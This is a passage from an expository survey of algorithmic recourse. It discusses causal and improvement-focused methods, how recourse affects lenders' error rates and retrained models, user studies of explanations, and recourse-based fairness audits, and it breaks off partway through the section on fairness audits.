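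Links between features can also make a decision harder to change. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if this person's spending rises by α for every extra unit of income, the raise has to be 0.5/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the person needs a raise of 1, twice as much as it seemed. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

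Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed searching for actions and their consequences together. Their method needs a causal model with an equation for every feature. Each equation combines the features that influence this one with a background factor, which stands for everything else about the person. For applicant A, the equation for savings might be

savings = 0.5 × income + u

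The program predicts the result of an action in three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from A's current data. Savings are 2 and half of A's income is 1.5, so u = 0.5.
2. Intervene by setting income to its new value, 3.8.
3. Predict everything that depends on income. Savings become 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 = 2.4, and the score is 10.

The search for the best action is then the *minimal-intervention problem*:

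minimise cost(a, x) subject to f(xₐ) = the desired decision, a ∈ F and xₐ ∈ P

Here a is an action, F is the set of actions open to the person, and xₐ is the profile after the action and all its consequences. The earlier formulation by Ustun and colleagues added the action to the original profile. Karimi and colleagues prove that this method is guaranteed in general to produce the intended profile only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also prove that the best intervention never requires more effort than a working action taken from a counterfactual explanation.

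Researchers tried the method on German Credit data with four features: sex, age, loan amount and repayment period. The model rejected a 32-year-old man's application for $1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary method's advice was to wait until he was 38. The new method's advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, with a prediction that the smaller loan would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 rejected applicants, following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following the new advice with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. These reductions depend on a causal model that the researchers fitted themselves with linear regressions, and nobody checked its predictions against people who had taken the advice.

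The user must also specify whether an action replaces the usual link between features or adds to it. Suppose A borrows $5,000 from relatives and keeps saving half of any raise. The loan and the savings from the raise add up, so a raise of $6,000 is enough. If the program wrongly treats savings as fixed at their new level after the loan, it will calculate that A needs a raise of $7,500.

These equations don't include how long a consequence takes. On the day after an $8,000 raise, A still has savings of 2 and scores 9.6, so A would be refused again if they reapplied at once. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) therefore adds time to the cost of an action, and warns that ignoring it can worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. The world may also change while a person is still acting on the advice. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues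 (2024) show that even causal methods designed to be robust can fail for this reason.

### When the causal model is only partly known

A lender seldom knows the equations. At best it may have a causal graph, which shows which features influence which others but not by how much. It can estimate average effects from data, but Plečko and colleagues show that these averages may not determine what will happen to one person.

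In their example, restated here in terms of a training course, people who skip the course get test scores that average 0, and people who take it get scores that average 1, with the same spread. The pass mark is 1. One person skipped the course and scored 0.5, half a point above that group's average. If the course adds one point to everybody's score, this person would have scored 1.5 with it and passed. But the course might instead reverse people's positions, so that those above average without it are equally far below average with it. This person would then have scored 0.5 again and failed. Both possibilities produce the same data, even in a randomised trial, because nobody can both take and skip the course on the same occasion.

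So an analyst has to add an assumption or accept a weaker answer. The standard assumption, which rules out the reversal, is that a person's background factor is added to the effects of the other features, as in the equation for A's savings. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, offers this option and an alternative that uses average effects, which makes the advice less specific to the individual. Both options require a high enough probability of approval instead of certain approval.

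The lender can also calculate a range. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that puts bounds on the expected effect of an action, even when unrecorded factors influence several features at once. If the lender knows only that A will save between nothing and half of any raise, the raise A needs is between $8,000 and $10,000. The cautious advice is then $10,000, the same figure the plain explanation gives. If a raise might also lead A to spend savings, up to $2,000 for every $10,000 of extra income, the cautious advice is a raise of about $11,100.

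### A second attempt is not a repeat of the first

All these methods treat the person who reapplies as the same person with one thing changed. Plečko and colleagues drop this assumption. They consider a student who fails an exam and is free to attend the teaching assistants' office hours before a resit. Their model of the score is

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Attending office hours adds 1 to a student's score, and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep each vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Ability stays the same for the resit, but stress and sleep take new values. The table compares the old and new predictions for students who skipped office hours the first time and attend them before the resit.

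| First score | Resit score if nothing else changes | Chance of passing with new stress and sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 (pass) | 57% |
| 0 | 1 (pass) | 50% |
| −1 | 0 (fail) | 36% |

The old approach guarantees that the first two students will pass and advises the third not to try. In the new model, all three have a moderate chance of passing, because low scores partly reflect bad luck and near misses partly reflect good luck. A method that guarantees success to anyone who reaches the threshold therefore overstates their chances, even if its causal equations are exactly right.

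Plečko and colleagues set out conditions, which they call *post-recourse stability*, for predicting such chances from existing records. Features that the action doesn't affect must keep the same background factors. For features it does affect, the lasting part of the background factors must stay the same, and the changeable part must come from the same distribution as before. The conditions fail, for example, if students are usually more tired when they resit an exam.

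When these conditions hold, the spread of results among people already in the new situation also applies to people who move into it. The records still don't show how closely a person's second result follows their first. The method describes this link with a number, τ. A value of 1 means people keep exactly their old rank among others in the same situation, and 0 means the old rank doesn't help predict the new one. The lender can't determine τ from a single set of records, so it has to try several values and see how much the answer depends on them.

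A lender with data on the same people before and after they acted can estimate τ and test whether this description of the link fits. If it doesn't, a third algorithm learns the second result directly from the before-and-after data. For linear models, the researchers prove that using the first result multiplies the unavoidable part of the squared prediction error by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the old and new background factors. With a correlation of 0.8, 36% of that error remains.

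The evidence for the last two algorithms comes from simulated second attempts, because the HELOC credit data contain only one record per applicant. With 500 simulated pairs, the test usually detected a violation of the assumptions, and the third algorithm's predictions were then the most accurate of those compared. All three algorithms need a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes. Real pairs would also come only from people who were refused and then acted. The methods can correct for this if recorded data explain who acts, but not if the reason is unrecorded, such as motivation.

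### Approval without improvement

A lender uses the score to predict repayment, but some actions raise the score without making repayment more likely. If applicant A borrows $20,000 from a relative for one week and applies on the third day, the lender sees savings of 4, calculates a score of 10 and approves the loan. After A returns the money, A is as able to repay the loan as before. The action is valid and probably the easiest one, so a method that minimises effort would recommend it if its list of actions included it.

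König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup address this in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022). They describe recommending such actions as advice to fool the predictor, and change the condition that an action has to meet:

| Method | Finds the cheapest change after which... |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | the model approves the new profile |
| Causal recourse | the model will probably approve the person |
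| Improvement-focused recourse | the person will probably be qualified, for instance able to repay |

Suppose a company screens applicants for programming jobs. A degree in software engineering teaches skills, whereas activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, is a sign of skills a person already has. A simple tool can generate daily activity automatically. The first two methods may recommend generating activity this way, but improvement-focused recourse recommends only actions that affect the causes of skill, such as getting the degree.

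In three simulated settings where people could benefit from gaming the model, almost nobody who followed the other two methods became better qualified. Improvement-focused advice reliably led to improvement, and ordinary causal recourse also led to improvement where every feature was a real cause. However, improvement-focused actions took more effort. An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier route to a loan, but might not if they can't repay the loan or if the trick won't work on the lender's next model.

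The method also requires more knowledge than causal recourse does, because someone has to know what makes people repay as well as how income affects savings. A lender's records are a poor guide to the causes of repayment, since they show repayment only for the people it approved.

### Effects on the lender's error rate

Recourse can leave a lender with more wrong decisions even when it makes applicants more likely to repay. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare a classifier's *risk*, its expected error rate, with and without recourse. They consider two extremes. In the *compliant* case, people who reach a new profile become as likely to repay as those who already had it. In the *defiant* case, their features change but their chance of repaying does not. "Defiant" does not imply bad intent, since people may follow useless advice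 in good faith.

Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone with a chance of at least 50%, and the advice brings each applicant exactly to that threshold. A repaid loan earns the lender $1,000, a default loses it $1,000, and a refusal earns nothing.

| | Approved | Able to repay | Wrong decisions | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 0 | 10 | 10 | $0 |
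| Recourse, compliant | 100 | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Recourse, defiant | 100 | 10 | 90 | −$80,000 |

Without recourse, the lender is wrong only about the ten people it refuses who would have repaid. With recourse, it approves everyone, and half of them default even in the compliant case. Advice that minimises effort moves people from a region where the model's predictions are fairly certain to the decision boundary, where they are no more accurate than chance.

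Fokkema and colleagues prove that this always happens, in both cases, under three conditions. The classifier must be the best possible one, people on its line must be equally likely to belong to either class, and larger changes must cost more, so that everyone stops at the line. In the compliant case, the error rate rises by

½ × (share of people who move) − (share who move and would have repaid anyway)

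For the 100 applicants, that is 50 minus 10. In a simulated example with two bell-shaped groups, the risk rose from about 0.1 to 0.31 in the compliant case and to 0.5 in the defiant case.

Further theorems weaken the first condition. In the defiant case, the risk rises whenever at least half of the refused people who act really were bad risks. In the compliant case, this share must exceed one half by a margin that depends on how accurately the classifier's line is placed. A reasonably good classifier will usually meet both requirements, but a bad one may not, in which case recourse can reduce its errors.

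In the experiments on census data, advice from the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues raised the risk of a logistic regression from 0.21 to 0.30 but lowered the risk of gradient-boosted trees from 0.15 to 0.05. The risk also rose in most of the tests on HELOC, while the results on a third dataset varied too much to tell. Nobody in these datasets had followed any advice. The researchers assumed the compliant case and used a second classifier to estimate who would have a good outcome.

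Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and needs rethinking. Their argument is strong for the defiant case, because the lender makes bad loans and borrowers default. In the compliant case, the argument depends on treating every wrong decision as equally harmful, whatever it replaces. Recourse increases the errors in the table fivefold, yet the lender is no worse off and 50 people receive loans that they repay. However, 50 others default, which may leave them worse off than if they had been refused. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ if lenders and applicants valued the outcomes differently.

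The result also suggests a remedy, which is to give advice that takes applicants past the decision boundary. If the advice brought all 100 applicants to a 90% chance of repaying, the lender would make 10 wrong decisions, the same number as without recourse. Methods that look for plausible profiles do this only by luck, because an ordinary profile can still belong to someone with an even chance of defaulting. Improvement-focused recourse can do it, since the user sets the required probability, but the applicants then have to do more.

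A lender may instead respond by making approval harder. Suppose anyone within 2 points of the approval line will act to reach it. With the line at 10, applicant A moves from 8 to 10. If the lender expects this and raises the line to 12, applicants who already score between 10 and 12 have to act to be approved, and A, now 4 points short, doesn't try. The same people get loans as when the line was 10 and nobody received advice.

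Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case a lender cannot do better than this, if its choice of models allows it to offset recourse exactly. Recourse then only creates work for everyone. In the compliant case, successful applicants have to become safer borrowers first, so the lender's losses can fall. In a summary for general readers, *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, Fokkema (2023) adds that counterfactual explanations can still help people understand a model when nobody has to act on them.

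### Retraining on people who followed the advice

A lender that retrains its model will eventually use data from people who acted on its advice. The advice then causes the model to change, an effect that the retraining tests in the previous section left out. If many applicants borrow money for a week to raise their savings balance, savings stop predicting repayment, and the next model will give them less weight. This puts later applicants who really did save at a disadvantage.

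Altmeyer used simulations to study how the data and the model shift when people carry out recourse. His main conclusion is that minimising each individual's burden neglects the hidden burdens that recourse imposes on others. He also argues that "first come, first served" is not the best policy for providing recourse. The remedies he tested include stricter decision thresholds for the advice and a version of ROAR, the robust method described earlier, that tries to preserve the classifier. Both require more of current applicants in order to protect later ones.

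König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when advice still works after people act on it and the lender retrains its model. They call advice *performatively valid* if the best retrained model still accepts every profile that the original model accepted, whatever mixture of old and new data the lender uses. This is guaranteed if, given a person's current features, knowing that they acted on advice doesn't help predict whether they are qualified.

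They prove that if no hidden factors influence several variables at once, advice can fail in only two ways. Both involve effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, rather than causes, such as a degree.

The advice may tell people to change an effect of the quality being predicted, which leaves the quality itself unchanged. If rejected programmers install a tool that generates activity, activity will no longer indicate skill. Once the model is retrained, it will stop counting activity in their favor and will again reject those who relied on the tool.

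The other way is less obvious, because the advice concerns only a real cause. Suppose half of a company's applicants have a degree. All the applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. Among those without a degree, the 45% who are qualified are active on GitHub and the rest are not. A model that accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified will reject only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The company advises them to get a degree.

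A degree does help, but this group starts from a low level. Only 18% of them are qualified afterwards, and on paper they look the same as everyone else with a degree. Suppose they make up 200 of the next 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants with a degree | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had it already | 400 | 220 |
| Got it on advice | 200 | 36 |
| Total | 600 | 256 (43%) |

The share is now below one half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including the 400 who never needed advice. The advice failed because the model had used GitHub activity to pick out the people who received it, and their new profiles no longer show this. If improvement-focused recourse required, say, a 50% chance of success, a version that used each person's record would not have recommended the degree, but a version based on averages might have, because 55% of people with degrees are qualified.

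König and colleagues identify two situations in which advice to change only the causes of an outcome is guaranteed to remain valid. In the first, the background factors are drawn afresh after the person acts, like the weather on another day. In the second, the background factors stay the same, and just as much can be inferred about them from the features after the action as before. This holds for many simple models, including linear ones with additive background factors. A company could also avoid the problem by removing all features that are effects of the outcome from its model, but this might make the model much less accurate.

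They tested the three kinds of advice in five simulated settings and one based on real college admissions data, where the task was to predict first-year grades. One third of the retraining data came from people who had followed advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. For people who had followed improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any setting, including three that the theory does not cover.

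The contrast is partly a result of the test design. The researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always chose the effect. Ordinary advice should work better where causes are easier to change, or where the model uses few effects. Every applicant in these tests also followed the advice exactly, and the program that generated the advice had the right causal model.

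### Designing the model and the advice together

Improvement-focused recourse corrects the advice and takes the model as given. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, adjust the model as well, so that it offers less reward for gaming. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The method repeats four steps:

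1. Calculate the action that each person would take under the current model, weighing a higher score against effort.
2. Use a causal model to predict how these actions change people's features and their true outcomes.
3. Retrain the model on the predicted data.
4. Stop when retraining no longer changes the model.

The result is a *stable* model, which remains the best fit after people have responded to it. A feature that people can raise without improving their true outcome becomes a worse predictor during this process, so the final model tends to give it less weight. The lender can simulate the process before publishing any advice, so it doesn't have to test the advice on real applicants.

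A setting, κ, determines how strongly people respond. Avasarala and colleagues prove that if κ is small enough, the process reaches a stable model that is close to the best one. For their data, the proof covers only values below about 0.00000001, which is far too small to be useful. In practice, the process also worked at much larger values. On records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, full retraining settled within a few rounds for every value tested. On a partly synthetic loan dataset, full retraining failed to settle at values of 5 and above, but a version that adjusts the model in small steps kept approaching a stable solution.

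The stable model's advantage over an ordinarily trained model grew as people responded more strongly. However, the people and their outcomes were again simulated. In the Taiwanese test, a logistic regression supplied the "true" scores, so the test measured agreement with that formula rather than with observed repayment. The method also assumes a linear model and a known causal graph. If the lender wrongly lists savings as a cause of repayment, the method will count money borrowed for a week as real improvement and keep rewarding it.

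## Experiments with people

Experiments can show whether real people understand explanations and make good plans with them. Simulations can't show this, because a simulated applicant understands every explanation and follows it exactly. Yet researchers seldom run experiments with people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method.

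### Learning how a system decides

Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a system's decisions. Their 127 volunteers used SafeLimit, a simulated app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features: the amount drunk, the time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

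In a training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for a series of people. After each guess they saw the right answer and one of three texts, depending on the experimental condition:

- a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units instead of 5
- a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units
- a plain statement that John was over the limit

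They then judged new people without any feedback or explanation, so their answers showed what they had learned.

Counterfactual explanations led to more accurate predictions than plain statements, but not more accurate than causal explanations. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the causal explanations and trusted them more. If the researchers had asked only about satisfaction, they would have concluded that counterfactuals were better, although people learned no more from them than from causal explanations.

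Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. Warren and colleagues suggest that applicants may find advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" easier to understand than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6. But a lender that uses such labels still has to tell applicants which scores count as good.

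Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an app gave advice on insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the advice with an alternative said they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reviews several. Celar and Byrne reused the alcohol task and found that counterfactuals improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. Wang and Yin found that explanations based on feature importance gave people a better understanding of a model that predicts reoffending. In a study by Lee and Chew, clinicians and laypeople relied less on wrong AI assessments when they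 saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. In a study by Yacoby and colleagues, judges assessing defendants before trial misread counterfactuals at first and ended up ignoring them. None of these tasks involved planning how to reverse a refusal, so the results are weak evidence about recourse.

### Planning a second application

Upadhyay and colleagues designed a task in which online participants played career counsellors for college students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé listed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. A course added one star to a skill, and participants could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable.

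The new application had to succeed, and the student had to be ready as soon as possible. Participants read that the students were short of money and might be evicted. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for a plan that failed.

A logistic regression decided which applications succeeded, using only the four ratings and not the timetable. The researchers used this to create two situations. In the *aligned* one, a student could finish the courses suggested by the explanation in two semesters. In the *misaligned* one, those courses took three semesters, although another successful plan took only two.

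The first experiment compared a counterfactual, which showed a résumé that would have been accepted, with *reason codes*, which listed the three most important skills in order. Credit-scoring companies already use such lists. The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals side by side. The researchers analysed data from 100, 100 and 102 people respectively, and each person used both types of explanation in their experiment.

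| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, counterfactuals and reason codes led to about the same share of successful plans. When the timetable was misaligned, however, about nine in ten of the successful plans based on a counterfactual included the extra semester, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. The counterfactual was always correct, so participants who were given one failed only if they changed it. Most of those who explained their changes said they wanted to save time.

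Applicant A could have the same difficulty. If childcare prevents A from working longer hours, the advice to earn $10,000 more is useless, and it leaves out that saving another $20,000 would also be enough. A list with income first and savings second would show A another option, but not how much to save. In the experiment, participants with reason codes often coped with a late course by choosing the next skill on the list.

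More detail about importance did not help. Successful plans for misaligned timetables took slightly longer with the bar chart than with reason codes. Participants' comments suggest that a very long bar made some of them insist on the top skill even when its courses came late.

Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points. The third experiment also included timetables in which a student could reach one of the two suggested résumés in two semesters but needed three for the other. With these timetables, plans based on the counterfactuals averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for plans based on reason codes. This supports offering people several options, as DiCE does. But when both options were slow, participants usually followed one of them anyway.

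The average number of semesters leaves out plans that failed, just as average cost in the benchmarks leaves out people whom a method doesn't help. This makes little difference in the first experiment, where the success rates were almost equal. In the third, reason codes led to faster plans but fewer successes. Under the study's bonuses, a two-semester plan was worth the risk if its chance of success was more than one in five. A real student might prefer to be sure of an internship one semester later.

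In every experiment, most participants preferred the other explanation to reason codes: 74% chose the single counterfactual, 76% the bar chart and 75% the pair of counterfactuals. Many liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals. As in the alcohol study, preferences poorly predicted how well an explanation worked.

Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their favourable results for reason codes may not carry over to real decisions. The résumés were artificial and the model was simple. The reason codes came directly from the model's true weights, so the same ranking was correct for every student. For a neural network, the most important features can differ from person to person, so reason codes might be much less reliable.

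Upadhyay and colleagues have more confidence in the negative result, which they regard as proof that counterfactuals can fail in this way. That is reasonable, since the experiment shows that a correct explanation can steer people away from a better plan when the model lacks a relevant fact. It doesn't show how often this happens to real applicants. They consider the misaligned timetable more realistic than the aligned one, but they chose how severe the conflict would be.

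No participant in these experiments was trying to reverse a refusal of their own or had to spend months earning more or repaying a debt. To measure whether explanations help applicants, researchers would have to follow them from a refusal to a later decision and compare those who received different explanations. They would also have to count the people who gave up, because an average over only those who reapplied would leave out the people the advice helped least.

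### Asking people what they can change

Most methods assume that the closest counterfactual is the most useful. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this in a pilot study with 20 online workers. Workers preferred the counterfactual favoured by proximity in only 64% of cases. The researchers later built a two-stage model of how people evaluate counterfactuals, which predicted their choices with 84% accuracy. This suggests that methods could use people's choices to learn a better measure than proximity. But the study measured which changes people preferred, not which ones they could carry out.

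A lender could also ask applicants what they could change. GAM Coach, a tool by Wang and colleagues, lets people set acceptable ranges for features and say how hard each would be to change. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, users found it helpful and preferred its personalised plans to the default ones. Again, these are users' opinions of the tool and don't show that the plans worked better.

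Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, divide personal limits into two kinds. A *hard constraint* rules out a feature that the person cannot change. *Soft constraints* express how difficult the remaining changes are, and the cost of an action becomes

Σ (person's weight for feature i) × (cost of changing feature i)

Suppose applicant A finds income harder to change than savings and gives savings a weight of 1. If the weight on income is 1.5, raising income by $10,000 has a cost of 1.5 and saving $20,000 has a cost of 2, so the method still recommends the change in income. If the weight on income is 3, the method recommends saving instead. A ranks the features in the same order in both cases, so a ranking alone does not determine which advice is better. If A rules out any change in income, the method must recommend saving.

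Budde and colleagues propose three ways to collect this information before the search begins. People can sort features into those they can and cannot change, sort them and also rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each one a score. The researchers assume that people will answer honestly because false answers would lead to advice that doesn't suit them. Even honest people may misjudge what they will be able to do.

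In tests on synthetic and real datasets, hard constraints could make recommendations much less plausible and less likely to be valid. Soft constraints had a smaller effect, but the method still sometimes recommended changing the features that people least wanted to change, as in the example with a weight of 1.5. Accounting for personal limits also revealed differences between social groups in the burden and plausibility of recourse. For example, if members of one group are more often unable to work longer hours, comparing groups as if everyone could take the same actions will underestimate that group's burden.

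These tests show how personal limits change a method's output, but not whether the advice becomes more useful to people. Asking about features may also miss the problem in the internship task, where the students could improve any of the four skills, but not in every semester. Questions about which skills they could improve would not have revealed that conflict.

### Finding a bias in a summary

Population summaries have a different reader, typically someone who has to decide whether a model is fit for use. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested whether AReS helps such readers notice discrimination. They wrote a rule-based model for bail decisions that required non-white defendants to change two features to get a favourable decision, and white defendants only one.

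The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to see either the AReS summary or a summary made by averaging individual recourses within each subgroup. After a short tutorial, participants answered whether the model was biased against a racial group, with "hard to determine" as one option. Those who saw a bias also described it in their own words. Two evaluators judged the descriptions, and the researchers dropped one response because the evaluators disagreed on it. Another 36 people took part in similar tests of a neural network and a logistic regression, which the researchers had also made biased.

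| Biased model | Summary | Reported a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of rules | AReS | 90% | 70% |
| Set of rules | Averaged recourses | 20% | 0% |
| Neural network | AReS | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Neural network | Averaged recourses | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | AReS | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Logistic regression | Averaged recourses | 88.9% | 44.4% |

The first test was unusually easy for AReS, because the model consisted of the same kind of rules as the summary. Most models that a lender would want to check cannot be written this way. AReS recovered the model's rules exactly, so its readers in effect saw the model itself. The averaged summary was wrong, and 80% of the people who saw it found the question hard to answer.

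AReS still did better on the neural network, which is a fairer test. For the logistic regression, the same share of people reported a bias with either summary, although AReS users described it correctly more often. One likely reason is that individual recourses under a linear model all follow from the same weights, so averaging them does less harm. The benefit of AReS may therefore be greatest for complex models. But the groups in these two tests had at most 18 people each, so a single answer could change a result by more than five percentage points.

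All three models were biased, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have had a perfect detection rate. The study included no fair model, so it didn't measure how often AReS makes people see discrimination that isn't there. The descriptions are better evidence, because participants had to identify what was wrong. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS may report biases that don't exist or hide ones that do, and recommend further investigation before anyone acts on its results.

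### What a list of rules leaves out

The GLOBE-CE paper showed how easily readers can identify the wrong bias. The researchers recruited 24 people with a background in AI and machine learning, gave them a short tutorial, and randomly assigned them to AReS or GLOBE-CE. They excluded seven people who failed a question testing their understanding of the concepts, then equalised the groups at eight people each.

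The first model was a decision tree with these rules for refused men and women:

| Group | What they have to obtain | Cost | Share of the refused group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | Job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Healthcare | 1 | 90% |

Both groups of participants saw the same rules, but only the GLOBE-CE group saw the costs and the percentages. Recourse is harder for men, whose average cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, compared with 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for women. From the rules alone, women seem worse off because one of their rules requires three changes, but only 10% of refused women have to make all three.

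Seven of the eight people in each group reported a bias. All seven in the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, while nobody in the AReS group did. If the study had measured only whether people detected a bias, as in the first column of results for AReS above, the two summaries would have scored the same.

The difference came from the extra numbers rather than from GLOBE-CE's search for a direction, which is the feature that distinguishes it from AReS. AReS could add the same numbers to its rules, because it already checks which people each rule matches. Rawal and Lakkaraju had recommended showing how often each rule succeeds, but a rule can succeed for everyone it matches and still apply to very few people.

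The correct answer also depended on the definition of bias. A woman who has healthcare but no job, property or savings must obtain three things, while a man in the same position needs only two. The model therefore treats two otherwise identical people unequally, even though the average burden is heavier for men. A participant who said that the model was biased against women would have been right about this comparison, but the study based its correct answer only on the average burden. An auditor would need to know about both the average burden and the unequal treatment.

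The second model was a linear classifier for the HELOC credit data. The researchers added an invented group of foreign workers and gave it higher recourse costs. With GLOBE-CE, five of eight people reported a bias and four described it correctly. With AReS, one reported a bias, nobody described it correctly, and seven found it hard to describe. This combination of dataset and model had also favoured GLOBE-CE in the benchmarks, but the result still shows that a poor search can hide a real difference between groups.

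Seven of 24 people who already worked with machine learning misunderstood the basic concepts after a tutorial. Loan managers and regulators might find the summaries even harder, and neither experiment shows how well they would do.

### How much detail readers want

Kavouras and colleagues, who developed GLANCE, studied the preferences of 55 people from six countries, mainly doctoral students and machine-learning researchers. They drew partly on the design of Warren's 2024 user tests of group counterfactuals.

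Participants first ranked three summaries: three actions from GLANCE, three actions from GLOBE-CE, and the default output of GLOBE-CE, which had 58 to 526 actions. The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda count, which gives more points for a higher place. GLANCE received 473 points, the default GLOBE-CE output 277, and the three-action GLOBE-CE summary 241.

Participants preferred GLANCE's three actions to summaries with dozens or hundreds of actions, even though the longer summaries had higher coverage and lower costs. The three-action version of GLOBE-CE came last, so participants were not simply choosing the shortest summary. The comparison counted each distance along a GLOBE-CE direction as a separate action, so the ranking is weak evidence of how people would judge a direction shown as a chart.

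Participants then compared pairs of methods whose names were hidden. All of them preferred GLANCE to methods with impractically low coverage. When neither method was better on both coverage and cost, 71.5% chose GLANCE. When a competitor was slightly better on both, 74.5% still chose GLANCE, explaining that its results varied less. In the benchmark's only case of this kind, the standard deviation of the average cost was 8.6 for the competitor and 1.4 for GLANCE.

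These answers suggest that experts value consistency and will accept some extra cost for a shorter summary, which helps a developer decide what to optimise. Participants said which summary they preferred but were not tested on what they had learned from it, so the answers don't show that a short summary helps anyone understand a model. More than half of the participants prioritised coverage, and some said they could not interpret the cost figures without knowing what the model was for.

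## Fairness audits, lending practice and the law

A lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still make it harder for refused members of one group to gain approval later. Suppose ten people from a northern district and ten from a southern district apply to the lender whose model approves anyone with 2 × income + savings ≥ 10. It approves five from each district. The other ten can change only their income:

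| District | Approved | Scores of those refused | Rise in income each needs | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 of 10 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 6 | $5,000, $5,000, $10,000, $10,000, $20,000 | $10,000 |
| South | 5 of 10 | 8, 6, 6, 6, 4 | $10,000, $20,000, $20,000, $20,000, $30,000 | $20,000 |

An audit of approval rates would find no difference between the districts, but refused applicants in the South need twice as large a rise on average. Researchers call this average a group's *burden*. The simplest definition of fair recourse requires every protected group, such as each sex or race, to have the same burden.

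A gap in burden doesn't prove discrimination. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, point out that refused applicants from one group may be farther from approval for reasons that affect repayment. They treat a gap as a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce it without seriously weakening its assessment of risk.

An average can also mislead about which group a model treats unfairly. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, imagine a company whose model refuses to recommend five employees of each of two races for promotion. The average cost of recourse is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, so the model seems unfair to the second. But four of the five people in the second group need a cost of at most 2, and the fifth person's cost of 6 raises the average. If employees can't realistically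 manage a cost above 2, the model seems unfair to the first race instead, because only 60% of that group have a way to gain promotion, compared with 80% of the second.

### Searching for unfair subgroups

Kavouras and colleagues built an audit method, FACTS, that applies several definitions of fairness at once. These are four of them:

| Definition | The model is fair if... | Needs a measure of cost? |
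|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | the same share of both groups can gain approval | No |
| Equal choice for recourse | both groups have the same number of actions that work for at least a set share of members | No |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | the same share of both groups can gain approval at or below a given cost | Yes |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | the lowest cost of getting a set share approved is the same for both groups | Yes |

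The first two definitions avoid disputes about cost. Suppose one action works for two employees and another works for only one of them. Whether the employees have equal costs depends on which action has the lower cost, and people may reasonably disagree about that. But one employee has two options and the other has one, whichever action has the lower cost.

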